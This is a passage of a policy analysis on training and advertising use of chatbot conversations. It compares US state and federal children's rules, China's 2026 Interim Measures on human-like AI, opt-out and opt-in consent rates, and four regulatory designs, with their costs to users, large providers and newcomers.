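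Duball notes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that most of the newer state laws on companion chatbots concern safety and require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind minors to take breaks, but it has no general rule on training or advertising.

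A federal rule on children under 13 applies to services aimed at them and to companies that know a user is under 13. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with changes that require separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to others for purposes outside the service, which the FTC has said include advertising and training AI. A children's chatbot company that trained its own model on its users' messages would not be disclosing them, so it would need a parent's general consent to collect the data but not the separate consent.

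### China's rule on companion chats

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants and education. The Measures would therefore probably not cover the nurse's conversation about her loan and her knee, but they would cover the same facts if she told an AI companion about her debts every evening.

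Article 16 of the final text, available in full in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations unless another law allows it or the user gives separate consent, which means agreeing to that particular use and not only to the general terms. Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat history, and may share conversations with third parties only with clear consent or a legal basis. The article does not stop a provider from using conversations to choose its own ads.

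The draft required separate consent to train on any conversation data, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that this would make such data "almost impossible to obtain" in practice. The final version lets companies train on ordinary conversations without this consent, but they must separate them from sensitive ones. Automated labels are often wrong, so a cautious company might ask for consent to use all conversations anyway.

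The article also adds less than it seems to, because China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already required separate consent for processing sensitive information. That law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The new measures' fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty and are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm thinks the measures are unlikely to cover providers outside China.

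*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps to comply with the new measures. The withdrawals show why a right to copy conversations matters. One woman lost a companion with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and other users tried to rebuild theirs elsewhere from old chats. The withdrawals do not show how much the consent rule burdens companies, because the companies were reacting to limits on emotional dependence and manipulation.

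### How many people change a setting

The effect of any rule that relies on users' choices depends on how many people make one. Chatbot companies have apparently not published how many users turn off training on their chats, so the best evidence comes from online advertising.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) studied an American industry programme that let people opt out of ads based on their browsing, and found that 0.23% of ad views came from people who had opted out. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie notices on a German website and concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if every box started unticked and people could ignore the notice.

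People answer differently when they must choose before continuing. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt with two similarly prominent buttons. Industry estimates of the share of people who agreed ranged from about a quarter to nearly half, depending on the apps and users counted.

These rates would affect a large provider and a small one very differently. The next table applies them to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and to a new chatbot with 50,000, using a quarter for the forced choice and 0.1% for the unticked box.

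| How the provider asks | ChatGPT users whose chats it could use | New chatbot's users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting already on, user may opt out | 1.197 billion | 49,885 |
| User must choose yes or no | 300 million | 12,500 |
| Setting off, user may opt in | 1.2 million | 50 |

People may feel more strongly about their chats than about cookies, so the real numbers could be quite different. A provider of ChatGPT's size would still have plenty of conversations under any of these systems, but a consent box that starts unticked could leave the newcomer with almost none. People who agree might also differ from other users, which would make the data less representative for both companies.

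### Four ways to protect the nurse's conversation

Lawmakers have used four main designs, often in combination. Each affects the nurse, her provider and a new competitor differently.

| Design | Cost to the nurse | Cost to the provider | Cost to a new competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with opt-out | She must find the setting before training starts. | Low, because few people opt out | Low, but its larger rival keeps nearly all its data |
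| Opt-in consent | One more question to answer, perhaps repeatedly | Loses many users' data | Highest, because it has few users to ask |
| Ban on particular uses | May miss an offer she would have liked | Loses some revenue and must identify banned uses | Low if the ban is simple, higher if it must classify every chat |
| Duty to delete | Loses her history and memory | Must remove copies from many systems | Must build deletion tools but has little old data to lose |

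Notice with an opt-out protects people who already worry about privacy and know where to find the setting. A nurse who asks a chatbot about her knee probably hasn't opened the settings. If she opts out a month later, the provider may already have trained on the conversation.

Opt-in consent would protect users by default, but its effect depends heavily on how companies ask. A company can ask users whether they want to "help improve the model for everyone" and repeat the question until they agree. Clear wording, equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons, and a limit on how often the company may ask would make users' answers more meaningful. Opt-in consent would put new companies at a real but limited disadvantage, because they can pay people for conversations or buy expert examples.

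A ban on particular uses requires nothing of users, and it works best when the rule is simple. A rule against choosing ads from past conversations would be easier to follow and check than a rule against choosing them from *sensitive* conversations, since the provider would not have to decide whether a conversation about sore knees and running shoes counts as health. It would also still allow ads based on the current question. The provider would lose some revenue. In Johnson and colleagues' study, ads shown to people who had opted out of behavioral targeting earned 52% less than comparable ads shown to people who had not. The loss could be smaller in a chatbot, where the current question is already a good guide to which ads are relevant.

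Unlike consent rules, a duty to delete chat transcripts limits what thieves, courts and foreign governments can later obtain. It might restrict training less than expected, because a company could train on recent conversations before the deletion deadline. But the model would then keep whatever it had learned from those conversations. To prevent that, the law would have to require deletion before training, or make companies destroy models built on data they should not have used. The FTC has occasionally done the latter. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Deletion would disrupt memory and personalised advertising more, because they depend on old conversations.
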